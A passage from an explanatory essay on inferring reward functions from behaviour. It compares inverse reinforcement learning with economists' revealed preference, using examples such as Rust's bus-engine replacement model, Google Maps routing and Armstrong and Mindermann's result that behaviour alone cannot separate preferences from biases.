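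4. The softmax rule turned these into a probability of replacement at each mileage, and so into the probability that Zurcher would have made exactly the decisions he did.
5. The computer adjusted the guess and repeated steps 3 and 4 until it could not raise that probability any further.

Rust ran this on an IBM PC, which took up to four minutes for each guess. Finally, he re-estimated everything together, including the mileage probabilities.

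The estimated costs are in units of the hidden costs' spread, σ, because the softmax rule depends only on the size of cost differences relative to σ. For the 1975 buses, a replacement costs about 10.1 units, and monthly running costs rise by 0.0023 units for every 5,000 miles. According to the company's records, a replacement cost $7,513, so one unit is about $746. An engine with 200,000 miles on it therefore costs about $68 a month more to run than a new one. For the newer buses, where a replacement cost $9,499, the same calculation gives $156 a month. This fits Zurcher's decision to replace the newer engines about 57,600 miles sooner, even though they cost more to replace.

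These estimates are imprecise. For the newer buses, the standard error on the rate at which costs rise is more than a third of the estimate. Rust also tried several other curve shapes and could not statistically reject any of them. He chose a straight line and a square root because they were simple, fit well and seemed plausible for buses. Zurcher suited this method well because he had over 20 years of experience and good reasons to get the decision right.

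### Routes in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg et al., 2023) applied the same approach to drivers. A state is a stretch of road, an action is a turn, and each stretch has a negative reward that depends on features such as travel time, distance and road surface. The road network has 200 million states. The team trained the model on 110 million trips, and the largest reward function had 360 million parameters. Training took the equivalent of 1.4 years on one GPU.

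A recommended route counted as correct only if it matched the driver's route exactly. Worldwide, the fastest route matched on 38.9% of trips. An existing method, which added hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads, reached 42.8%. The learned reward function reached 49.6%, a relative improvement of about 16% over the hand-tuned method. In tests on mopeds and scooters in nine metropolitan areas, the improvement was about 24%.

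If the team had copied the drivers' turns directly instead of inferring rewards, they would have needed a separate policy for each of 200 million destinations, because the right turn depends on the destination. With one reward function, a computer can find the best route to any of them.

It's less clear how much of this reward function describes what drivers want. In the test areas, a neural network that used only general features of the roads matched 46.3% of car trips. A model with a separate adjustment for every stretch of road matched 49.3%, and the two combined matched 50.3%. Some of those adjustments correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, for example, the map wrongly listed a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate never closes. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model learned to give it a higher reward. This improves the recommendations, but it makes up for the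 map error and doesn't show that drivers especially like that road. The trips also came from people using Google's navigation, so many were presumably following a route Google had suggested.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Even a perfect record of behaviour fits more than one reward function. Suppose a man is either at home or at a café, and each day he can stay or go to the other place. He gets a reward of −1 for going to the café, 1 for staying there, and 0 for staying at home or going home. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, staying at the café forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so going there from home and then staying is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.

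We can pick any number Φ(s) for each state s and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. If Φ is 0 for home and 10 for the café, the reward changes by 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 for going to the café, 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 for staying there, and 0 − 10 = −10 for leaving it.

| | Reward | Learned value | Changed reward | New learned value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At home, stay | 0 | 7.2 | 0 | 7.2 |
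| At home, go to the café | −1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| At the café, stay | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| At the café, go home | 0 | 7.2 | −10 | −2.8 |

Under the original rewards, the man dislikes the trip but likes being at the café. Under the changed rewards, he loves setting out, gets nothing from being there, and hates leaving. But the gap between his two options is still 0.8 at home and 2.8 at the café, so he makes the same choices.

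Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this always works. Over a whole life, the additions come to

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Every term cancels except −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. The change shifts the return of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. The same reasoning explains why a complete record of dopamine responses couldn't show whether a monkey found the juice or the light rewarding.

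We can choose Φ so that the reward for each action is the logarithm of how often the agent takes it. This function fits any softmax agent perfectly, but it assumes that the agent likes whatever it does. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025) show that the function still correctly measures how much better one policy is than another for the agent, as long as the environment stays the same.

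We can also make some predictions without choosing between the two reward functions. If someone offers the man a bonus of known size for each trip to the café, we add the same number to both, and they still predict the same behaviour.

Even more reward functions can fit an agent's choices if rewards can change over time. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula in which we can pick any learned value for each state at each moment and then calculate rewards that fit the choices. To narrow these down, they look for the rewards that change as few times as possible. Their algorithm works backwards from the last choice and keeps one reward function for as long as it can explain what the agent did. For the woman who gave up her marathon to write a novel, it might find a single change on the day she switched, even if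 her rewards had actually drifted for months.

### What we have to fix in advance

Economists usually deal with this problem by assuming part of the answer. In 2002 Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar worked out how much they have to assume. Suppose we know how often the agent takes each action in each state, and where each action leads. These facts determine all the remaining rewards if we also fix three things:

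- the discount factor
- the distribution of the hidden bonuses and costs
- the reward for one reference action in every state

One reference reward per state is enough to find the others. If a state has three actions, there are three rewards to find, but the choice probabilities contain only two independent numbers because they must add up to 1. The reference reward provides the third. We can use the choice probabilities to find the differences in learned value between the actions, then use the reference action to find the learned values themselves. Subtracting the future part of each learned value gives the reward.

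Some reference rewards are easy to defend. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people who read serialized fiction one episode at a time. The study assumes that a reader who gives up on a story gets nothing more from it. Other reference rewards are harder to defend, even if they seem natural. If we assume that an ordinary day of staying put is worth 0 to the man with the café, wherever he is, we get the changed rewards in the table, including the 8 for setting out. If we assume instead that staying at home and going home are each worth 0, we get the original rewards. Both assumptions fit his behaviour perfectly.

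The distribution of the hidden costs matters most when someone almost always makes the same choice. If someone takes one of two actions 99.9% of the time, the softmax rule implies a gap of 6.9 between them. If the hidden costs follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the gap is about 5.6. This applies to Zurcher, who kept the engine in more than 99% of his decisions.

The discount factor can matter far more. Rust also estimated a version in which Zurcher cared only about the current month, with γ = 0. Converting both sets of estimates to dollars gives:

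| | Newer buses | 1975 buses |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of replacing the engine | $9,499 | $7,513 |
| Extra monthly cost at 200,000 miles, if γ = 0.9999 | $156 | $68 |
| Extra monthly cost at 200,000 miles, if γ = 0 | about $5,000 | about $2,800 |

A manager who ignores the future has no reason to replace an engine until a single month's running costs come close to the price of a new one. The second version can therefore explain Zurcher's replacements only if old engines were implausibly expensive to run. Anyone who has seen a garage's accounts would reject such high costs, but Rust had no data on monthly running costs to check them against.

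His statistical test did favour the forward-looking version, with a p-value of 0.0004 for all the buses together. Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, repeated the analysis and found a small error in the original data processing, which had rounded some mileages up instead of down. Correcting it barely changed the result.

But this test of whether Zurcher looked ahead depends on the assumption that costs rise in a straight line with mileage. When Rust let costs follow a more flexible curve with three adjustable numbers, the short-sighted version fit the combined data from all the buses very slightly better than the forward-looking one. When he let costs be any function of mileage, the two versions fit equally well.

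### Watching the agent in a second environment

Suppose the café closes for a month, so that anyone who sets out for it comes home again. The man knows this, and follows the softmax rule with σ = 1. Under the original rewards, setting out gives him a reward of −1 and achieves nothing, so he does it only 27% of the time. Under the changed rewards, setting out itself gives him a reward of 8, so he does it more than 99.9% of the time. Watching him for a few days would show which set of rewards is right.

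While the café is closed, he ends up at home whether he sets out or stays. Any difference in how often he chooses each option must therefore come from the immediate rewards, and it tells us that setting out is worth 1 less than staying. When the café is open, the difference in value between the two options also includes future rewards. Subtracting the part we already know leaves how much better it is to be at the café than at home, which is the quantity Φ allowed us to vary. We can now determine the rewards up to a constant added to all of them, so we can't tell from his choices whether his days are good or bad overall.

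According to Rawat and Rust, Haoyang Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that two environments are generally enough to infer the reward function, if they differ sufficiently in what follows each action and we know the discount factor and the noise. Later work found that observing agents with different planning horizons can also reveal the discount factor. But if the environments are nearly the same, small errors in the data can still cause large errors in the inferred rewards.

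A good estimate of a reward function should help an agent learn new behavior when its environment changes. Researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot to copy an expert, then disabled two of its legs. The robot failed completely when trained with a method that mixed up rewards with the way its body worked. A method designed to separate the two recovered a reward function that let the robot learn a new way to crawl. But this method is guaranteed to separate them only if the reward depends on the state alone and an action taken in a given state always has the same result, and human choices rarely meet either condition.

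With people, closing the café helps only if the man's rewards stay the same and he knows that it's closed. If he keeps setting out because nobody told him, we would wrongly conclude that he loves the walk.

### Comparison with revealed preference

An economist studying a shopper's receipts and an engineer studying a driver's routes both assume that the person chooses well. They then look for numerical scores for the options that would make the person's choices the best available.

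| | Revealed preference | Inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Purchases, with prices and spending | States, actions and what followed |
| What varies | Prices and income | The state and, ideally, the environment |
| Main assumptions | One unchanging utility function, and more is better | Correct beliefs, a known discount factor, a known distribution of noise and a reference reward in each state |
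| Result | A ranking of baskets, or bounds on one | Sizes of rewards, in units of the noise |
| Can behaviour contradict it? | Yes, if purchases violate GARP | Not in one environment, unless we restrict the rewards |

The last row shows how much Samuelson's method depends on price changes. The tea and coffee shopper could contradict herself because the same two baskets were on offer at different prices. In inverse reinforcement learning with a single environment, each state has a fixed set of options and consequences, so we can always find rewards that fit. Adding a second environment works like changing the prices. It narrows the set of reward functions that fit and, if there are enough actions, can show that no single reward function fits both sets of choices.

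The analogy fails because a shopper can read the price of coffee, but Zurcher had to forecast how an engine would age. If he overestimated the danger of breakdowns, Rust would have mistaken his error for a high cost of running old engines. When we are sure of the reward, we can use choices to infer beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed servers want only to win the game, and used their choices to infer what they believed about their serves. The study concluded that those beliefs were distorted. Inferring both beliefs and rewards from the same choices would require much stronger assumptions about at least one of them.

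Inferring a reward function from a sequence of actions also depends on a discount factor. Afriat's theorem doesn't need one because it treats each purchase as complete in itself. In Zurcher's case, changing the discount factor changed the estimated cost of an old engine from $156 a month to about $5,000.

In a GARP test, random choices create violations, and economists have to decide how many to tolerate. In inverse reinforcement learning, the same randomness lets us infer the size of a reward. If the man with the café always made the better choice, we would know only that going there has a higher reward than staying at home. Because he sometimes stays, we can calculate how much higher from how often he goes. This tells us more than the ranking we get from receipts, but it depends entirely on the assumption that the noise follows the softmax rule. Lichtenstein and Slovic found lopsided preference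 reversals that no softmax rule with fixed values would produce.

*Uncovering Utility Functions from Observed Outcomes* (Grześkiewicz, 2025) combines the two methods in an algorithm called PEARL, which fits a utility function to purchases using a loop like the one in inverse reinforcement learning. PEARL starts with a guess, finds the cheapest basket that would be at least as good as the shopper's under that guess, and adjusts the guess to shrink the difference in cost. Suppose the first guess is that only the number of packets matters. In week 1, with tea at $1 and coffee at $2, the tea and coffee shopper paid $9 for 5 packets when 5 packets of tea would have cost $5. To shrink the $4 difference, PEARL raises the value it assigns to coffee.

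Unlike Afriat's method, PEARL can use a smooth neural network as the utility function, which makes it easier to predict how demand will respond to new prices. In simulations, it recovered the true utility function when Grześkiewicz specified the right form in advance, and it predicted demand better than standard machine learning methods. The simulated shoppers maximized utility by design, apart from some added noise, so real supermarket customers, like those Chen and colleagues studied, would be a harder test. PEARL borrows the loop from inverse reinforcement learning, but it treats each purchase separately and ignores its future consequences.

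Rawat and Rust describe another approach, a revealed preference test of whether people are making good decisions given that paying attention takes effort. William Hoiles and colleagues applied it to YouTube comments in 2020. Their method infers both a reward function and how much people mind the effort of paying attention, so a choice that looks careless may be the best one for somebody who didn't think it was worth looking closely.

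## Why behaviour alone does not fix the objective

A careless comment on a video may be a mistake. Inverse reinforcement learning usually rules out such mistakes by assuming that people choose well apart from some random noise. If we drop that assumption, we have to use a single record of behaviour to infer both what a person wants and how good they are at getting it.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) defines a *planner* p as whatever turns a reward function R into behaviour, written as a policy π, so p(R) = π. The planner includes all of a person's biases and bad habits as well as their good sense. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with an observed policy if together they produce it.

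### One cake, four explanations

Suppose a man eats a slice of cake every night. At least four pairs are compatible with this:

| | Reward for eating | Reward for skipping | Planner | What a friend should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake-lover | 1 | 0 | Picks the highest reward | Bring cake |
| Perverse cake-hater | −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest reward | Take the cake away |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Eats cake, whatever the rewards | Nothing makes any difference |
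| Weak-willed dieter | 0 | 1 | Picks the highest reward, unless cake is in front of him | Keep cake out of the house |

Now suppose he asks his wife one morning to lock the cake away. Most of us would conclude that he is a dieter, but two far-fetched explanations also fit his behaviour. He could be a rational man who enjoys asking for cake to be locked up in the morning and enjoys eating it at night, or a creature of habit for whom making this request is another habit.

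Watching an agent in a second environment can remove most of the ambiguity if the agent chooses well. It doesn't help here, because each explanation can be extended to cover whatever the man does next. Armstrong and Mindermann make this point by assuming the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every possible situation, so further watching would add nothing.

### Any reward function fits

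"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" first shows that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the policy. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward function unless we assume something about the planner. In the paper, this is a case of David Hume's principle that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

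They also work out how badly a helper could do, measured by *regret*, the difference between the best possible return and the return the helper achieves. Suppose the friend can bring either cake or salad, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to the man. If the friend brings cake when cake is worth −1 and salad 1, the regret is 2, the largest possible. If the friend flips a coin instead, the expected return is 0 and the regret is 1. No strategy guarantees a regret below 1. In general, whatever a helper does, some compatible reward function gives it at least half of the maximum regret.

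This theorem closely follows one that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for corrupted reward signals. A referee pointed this out in the published NeurIPS reviews of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), and recommended more emphasis on the second result, on simplicity.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Theorems like the first one often have little practical importance, because we can prefer simple explanations to complicated ones. We expect the sun to rise tomorrow, even though a contrived theory could fit every sunrise so far and predict that it won't. Perhaps we can reject the perverse cake-hater explanation for the same reason.

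Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Suppose the shortest program for everything the man does is 1,000,000 bits long. Suppose also that it takes at most 100 bits to apply a planner to a reward function, or to turn a policy into a planner that always follows it. Adding at most 100 bits to a program for any compatible pair produces the man's behaviour, so no pair can be shorter than 999,900 bits. The creature of habit, who has a reward of 0 for everything, takes at most 1,000,100 bits, which is within 200 bits of the simplest possible pair.

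The same is true of an extreme version of the cake-lover, whose reward function assigns 1 to the action he takes in each situation and 0 to every other action. His planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.

The explanation that a person hates cake but perversely chooses what they hate is also simple. If we reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse it back, the behaviour stays the same and the program describing them is barely longer. This works for any pair of planner and reward function, including the true one. A preference for simplicity therefore can't distinguish a person's reward function from its opposite.

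The remaining step is that the pair we would consider reasonable is much more complicated than these. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture and give three arguments for it:

- A reasonable pair has to specify the size of every bias in every situation, such as how much a Social Security number changes someone's offer for chocolates and how much it changes their offer for wine.
- People disagree about what is rational. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people gave different answers about which choices between certain gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A pair that settles such questions contains information that isn't in the behaviour.
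- Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple way to separate people's aims from their mistakes for a very long time, and haven't found one.

I would not put much weight on these arguments. 

They show that the reasonable pair is complicated, but the man's behaviour is complicated too, and the conjecture requires the pair to be longer than the shortest description of that behaviour. If people do act by applying something like a planner to something like a reward function, the shortest program for their behaviour might contain both, and the creature of habit would be the same program with some extra code around it. In the usual version of Occam's razor, each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, so even if the creature of habit were only 20 bits longer than the simplest pair, it would be about a million times less likely.

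A similar argument would cause trouble for physics, where a "law" that merely lists every event fits all the data. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* responds with a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity requires. This theory makes the same predictions as general relativity, so we can use either one. Two accounts of the man's reward function can also make the same predictions, but differ on whether his friend should bring cake or take it away.

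The result about opposite reward functions does not depend on the conjecture, since choosing the lowest number is no harder to program than choosing the highest. It does assume a reasonable programming language. A language could be designed to express the true pair as the single character "0" and make every other pair enormously long, but we would need to know the true pair to design it.

Other measures of simplicity don't help much. Penalizing slow programs doesn't count against the creature of habit, because his planner takes no longer to run than a program that simply produces his behaviour. Penalizing only complicated reward functions favours him even more, and penalizing only complicated planners favours the extreme cake-lover. A mixture of the two men would satisfy a requirement that the planner and reward function be about equally complicated.

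Even if the shortest program contained a real reward function, that function might be an innate rule like the one Byrnes describes, and the friend couldn't learn from such a rule whether the man now wants to give up cake.

### What the chooser believed

All four explanations assume that the man knows he is eating cake. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024) describes Sam, who eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado. An economist who inferred that she likes wasabi by the spoonful would make bad predictions about her next meal. *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (Hausman 2000), among other earlier work, argues that a choice reveals a preference only if we know what the chooser believed. Even with a perfect planner, any choice fits any preference if the chooser has suitable beliefs. For example, a fully rational dieter would eat cake every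 night if he believed that it made him thinner.

Economists' models of shoppers usually avoid the problem of unknown beliefs by assuming that people know what they are buying. This is fairly safe for tea and coffee but much less so for pensions. Hausman concludes that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. He thinks its defenders were right to want economics to be testable but wrong to infer that economists must not refer to mental states. We can test a claim about beliefs and preferences together, for example by telling a man who is eating cake how many calories it contains. If he keeps eating, though, we still don't know whether he likes cake or doesn't believe us.

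Bets may not let us measure beliefs separately from objectives. Suppose an ice-cream seller is equally happy with a ticket that pays $10 if it rains tomorrow and one that pays $10 if it doesn't. She may think the chance of rain is 50% and find $10 equally useful in either weather. Or she may think the chance is only 25%, but find $10 three times as useful on a wet day, when she sells nothing. Both explanations fit, since 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1. When the usefulness of money depends on the outcome in this way, decision theorists call it *state-dependent utility*. Baccelli (2019) describes it as a challenge to the possibility of inferring beliefs from choices. He argues that it can be overcome even when the chooser has no influence over the outcome, though earlier writers had thought such influence necessary.

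Uncertainty about an agent's beliefs can prevent us from predicting its choices even when we know its goal and it chooses perfectly. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine an AI system that chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how well each works in one group of patients. It then moves to patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. The earlier results fit two models of the disease. In one, the first treatment works for 20% of the new patients and the second for 80%. In the other, the first works for 80% and the second for 40%. Since we can't tell which model the system has learned, we can't predict which treatment it will choose. In other cases, the data do rule out some choices, particularly if the blood pressure that the drug produces was already common among the earlier patients.

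### Small errors in the planner

In practice, researchers choose a planner, often the softmax rule, and hope it is close enough. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied what happens when it isn't. According to the summary in *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), a wrong planner almost always leads to a wrong reward function. But the softmax rule will still identify the best policy if people take the best action more often than any other.

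The softmax rule gets the sign of a dieter's preference right only if he gives in less than half the time. Suppose a man would rather skip cake but gives in on three nights out of seven. The rule implies that skipping is better by ln(4/3), or about 0.3 units, which has the right sign. If he gives in on six nights out of seven, the rule implies that cake is better by ln 6, or about 1.8 units, and more data showing the same pattern would only make us more confident in that wrong conclusion.

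In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate found that a small error in the assumed planner often leads to a large error in the inferred reward function. Under the softmax rule, for example, if a man skips cake once in 1,000 nights, the implied reward gap between eating and skipping is 6.9 units. If he skips it once in 10,000 nights, the gap is 9.2. The two probabilities differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and we would need to observe him for decades to tell them apart.

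The problem can be worse when actions vary continuously, as in how hard a driver presses a brake. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Hong and colleagues that arbitrarily small errors in the planner can then produce almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred rewards. Many errors do less damage, but an observer who has only the behaviour can't easily tell which kind they have made.

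### Deciding what counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann propose addressing the problem by adding *normative assumptions* about the planner or the reward function, which no observation of behaviour could establish. One might be that people who ask in the morning to be stopped in the evening usually mean it, which would support the view that the dieter wants to stick to the diet.

In the optimistic case described in Stuart Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020), we would need few such assumptions. We label a few examples, such as that anchoring is a bias, and an algorithm works out the general categories of preference, belief and bias. It can then use everything people have written about their own aims and failings. Without the labels, this writing is just more behaviour to interpret, and the man who says he is trying to give up cake might simply enjoy saying so.

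In the pessimistic case, the categories don't divide neatly. Armstrong thinks anchoring is formally very close to a taste. A number on a form can make someone offer more for chocolates, and so can attractive wrapping, but many of us would call only the first effect a mistake. Anchoring also has little in common with hindsight bias, so learning to recognize one might not help the algorithm recognize the other. The algorithm would do well near the labelled examples and go wrong further away, and making it more intelligent wouldn't help.

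Sammy Martin, in a reply to Armstrong, suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. A dieter eats cake but would approve of a friend who hid it. If his preferences are the same when he acts and when he approves, and only his biases differ, the mismatch is evidence about those biases. This seems a useful way to reduce the number of assumptions needed, but it still requires an assumption about which source to trust when they conflict, since people may also approve of things to look good.

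### Learning from tasks with known rewards

Another approach is to learn how behaviour relates to rewards from cases where we already know the rewards. Schwarzer and colleagues train a neural network on many tasks, each with examples of behaviour and a sample of situations labelled with their true rewards. The network then predicts the rewards in a new task from behaviour in that task, so nobody has to describe the planner.

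They tested this on a simulated robot arm, usually with 1,280 training tasks. In one experiment, the demonstrations were only gestures, in which the arm reached towards where an object should go but never picked anything up. A policy trained on the inferred rewards brought the object 82% of the way to its goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitated the gestures brought the object no closer to its goal.

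The method also worked when the demonstrator consistently reached for the wrong place, as long as the true goal could be worked out from the demonstrations. If the training data contain enough people who do the opposite of what they want, the network can learn to reverse their choices, so the perverse cake-hater is no longer a problem in this setting. The researchers prove that with enough data, and under some technical conditions, the method approaches the best guess the behaviour allows.

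The main condition is that the new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training behaviour. A network trained only on perverse demonstrators can't detect that a new one is rational. Training also requires the true rewards, which are available for a simulated arm because the researchers wrote them.

For people, we might pay volunteers to reach a goal and treat the payment as the reward. We would then have to assume that they want the money and that they use the same planner in the laboratory as at home. We have reason to doubt the second assumption, because supermarket customers' consistency in an experiment didn't predict their consistency in the shop.

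### Treating the person as still learning

Some mistakes disappear with practice. A new subscriber to a film service may try several genres before finding out that she likes thrillers, and an observer who assumes that she already chooses well will get her tastes wrong. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* what we can infer about her if we see her choices but not how much she enjoys each film.

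Suppose we watch someone make repeated choices, and assume at first only that she is a *no-regret learner*, meaning that her average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero. We can then learn which option is best for her simply by guessing, at each step, that it was her last choice. If rewards run from 0 to 1, our total error is at most 1 more than her own.

When several objectives fit an agent's behaviour, we generally can't tell from the behaviour alone which one it has. If a man eats cake every night from the start, he has no regret if cake is worth 1 and everything else 0. He also has none if all desserts are worth the same. No method can distinguish these two cases from his choices, so we wouldn't know whether to bring him another dessert when there is no cake.

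If we make the stronger assumption that the learner follows the softmax rule, with learned values that approach the true ones, we can infer how much better one option is than another from how often she chooses each. If she ends up choosing cake 60% of the time, fruit 30% and cheese 10%, cake is better than fruit by ln 2, or about 0.7 units, and fruit is better than cheese by ln 3, or about 1.1. Her early mistakes matter less as the record of her choices grows.

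This is an improvement for tasks that people master. But both versions assume that the learner's mistakes fade or become random, so they don't apply to the weak-willed dieter. If he is still eating cake after twenty years, the method will infer that he wants cake. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the softmax rule doesn't capture people's limited rationality, and leave better models to later work.

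### Changing how people answer

We could also try to get people to choose the way the assumed planner does. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, asked people to compare short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid. Each move cost 1 point, a coin earned 1, and reaching the goal earned 50. Suppose one clip shows the vehicle collecting a coin and the other shows it heading straight for the goal. Someone who adds up the points earned in each clip prefers the first, while someone who judges the quality of the driving prefers the second. An algorithm that assumes people judge in one of these ways will misinterpret the choices of those who judge in the other.

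In the experiments, showing people the relevant scores, training them to judge in a particular way, and rewording the question each brought their answers closer to at least one of the assumed models. Showing the scores isn't practical outside an experiment, because it requires knowing the reward function. People trained on one task failed to apply the training to a new one, possibly because they were tired. These methods can improve answers to a questionnaire, but they don't help us interpret what people do unprompted.

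### How people read each other

People infer each other's aims all the time, and often agree about them. Collette, Pauli and colleagues, in *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, cite evidence that toddlers begin to understand preferences at 16 to 18 months, and that three-year-olds use what they infer about other people's preferences to guide their own decisions. These inferences need explaining, because the theorem seems to rule them out.

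Armstrong and Mindermann answer that the theorem also applies to people, so people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. The study by Collette and colleagues is consistent with this. Participants watched artificial agents choose between slot machines that paid out different foods. The participants' own choices and brain activity suggested that they inferred how much the agents valued each machine, instead of just copying the agents' choices. But the researchers had designed the agents to choose the best machine most often, so participants could do well by assuming that the agents were pursuing a goal. The experiment didn't test how participants would have interpreted an agent that consistently chose against its own preferences.

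If we could copy these shared assumptions into an algorithm, it would make judgements that most people find reasonable, which may be all that the man's friend needs. Armstrong worries that this approach is circular, because the ability to interpret other people is part of human behaviour, mixed up with everything else the brain does, and we may need that same ability to pick it out.

People seem to interpret others' behaviour partly by imagining themselves in the same position. This should work well for thirst and pain, which nearly everyone shares, and less well for unusual tastes. People also have blind spots about their own biases, and an algorithm that copied their judgement would copy those blind spots too.

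### Looking inside the brain

Two people can behave identically for different reasons, though the difference may be visible in their brains. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he will win.

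In this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites. If we could read Alice's thoughts as a computer program, we could check whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is high, or estimates it from Bob's manner and calls when it is low. But this works only if we know that the variable labelled "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning. A brain's signals have no labels, so we have to work out what they mean in some other way.

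The Tübingen project *Neurally Revealed Preference and Beliefs over Resolving Uncertainty* aims to infer beliefs as well as preferences, which would also address Hausman's problem. But it assumes that activity in the ventral striatum encodes reward prediction errors. If the activity were the negative of a prediction error, the same method would yield the opposite preferences. Researchers usually fix the sign by giving people money or juice and assuming that they want it. Caplin and Dean's axioms can show that a signal is not a prediction error, but they can't determine the sign of a signal that satisfies them.

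We could identify a reward signal by whether it trains behaviour, which would avoid assuming what the animal wants. But action prediction errors in the tail of the striatum train mice without carrying reward, so training behaviour isn't enough to make a signal a reward signal. The same signal could also train a man to eat cake whether he is a cake-lover or a weak-willed dieter. To tell which he is, we would need to find whatever represents the dieter's wish to stop, and know that it was a wish.

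### Acting without settling the question

Sometimes a helper can do well without knowing which explanation is right. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, recommend considering every reward function that fits the data and choosing the action whose worst-case loss is smallest. Suppose the man is either a cake-lover or a dieter, and his friend can bring cake, fruit or nothing:

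| | Reward if he is a cake-lover | Reward if he is a dieter | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fruit | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The friend should bring fruit, which is at most 0.4 worse than the best option. We can also use the method to see when the data are too weak for the purpose, because every option then has a large worst-case loss.

But the friend had already ruled out everyone who might dislike fruit, including the perverse cake-hater. If we instead allow any planner, every reward function fits the data, including one that assigns fruit −1 and cake 1. The worst-case loss is then 2 for all three options.
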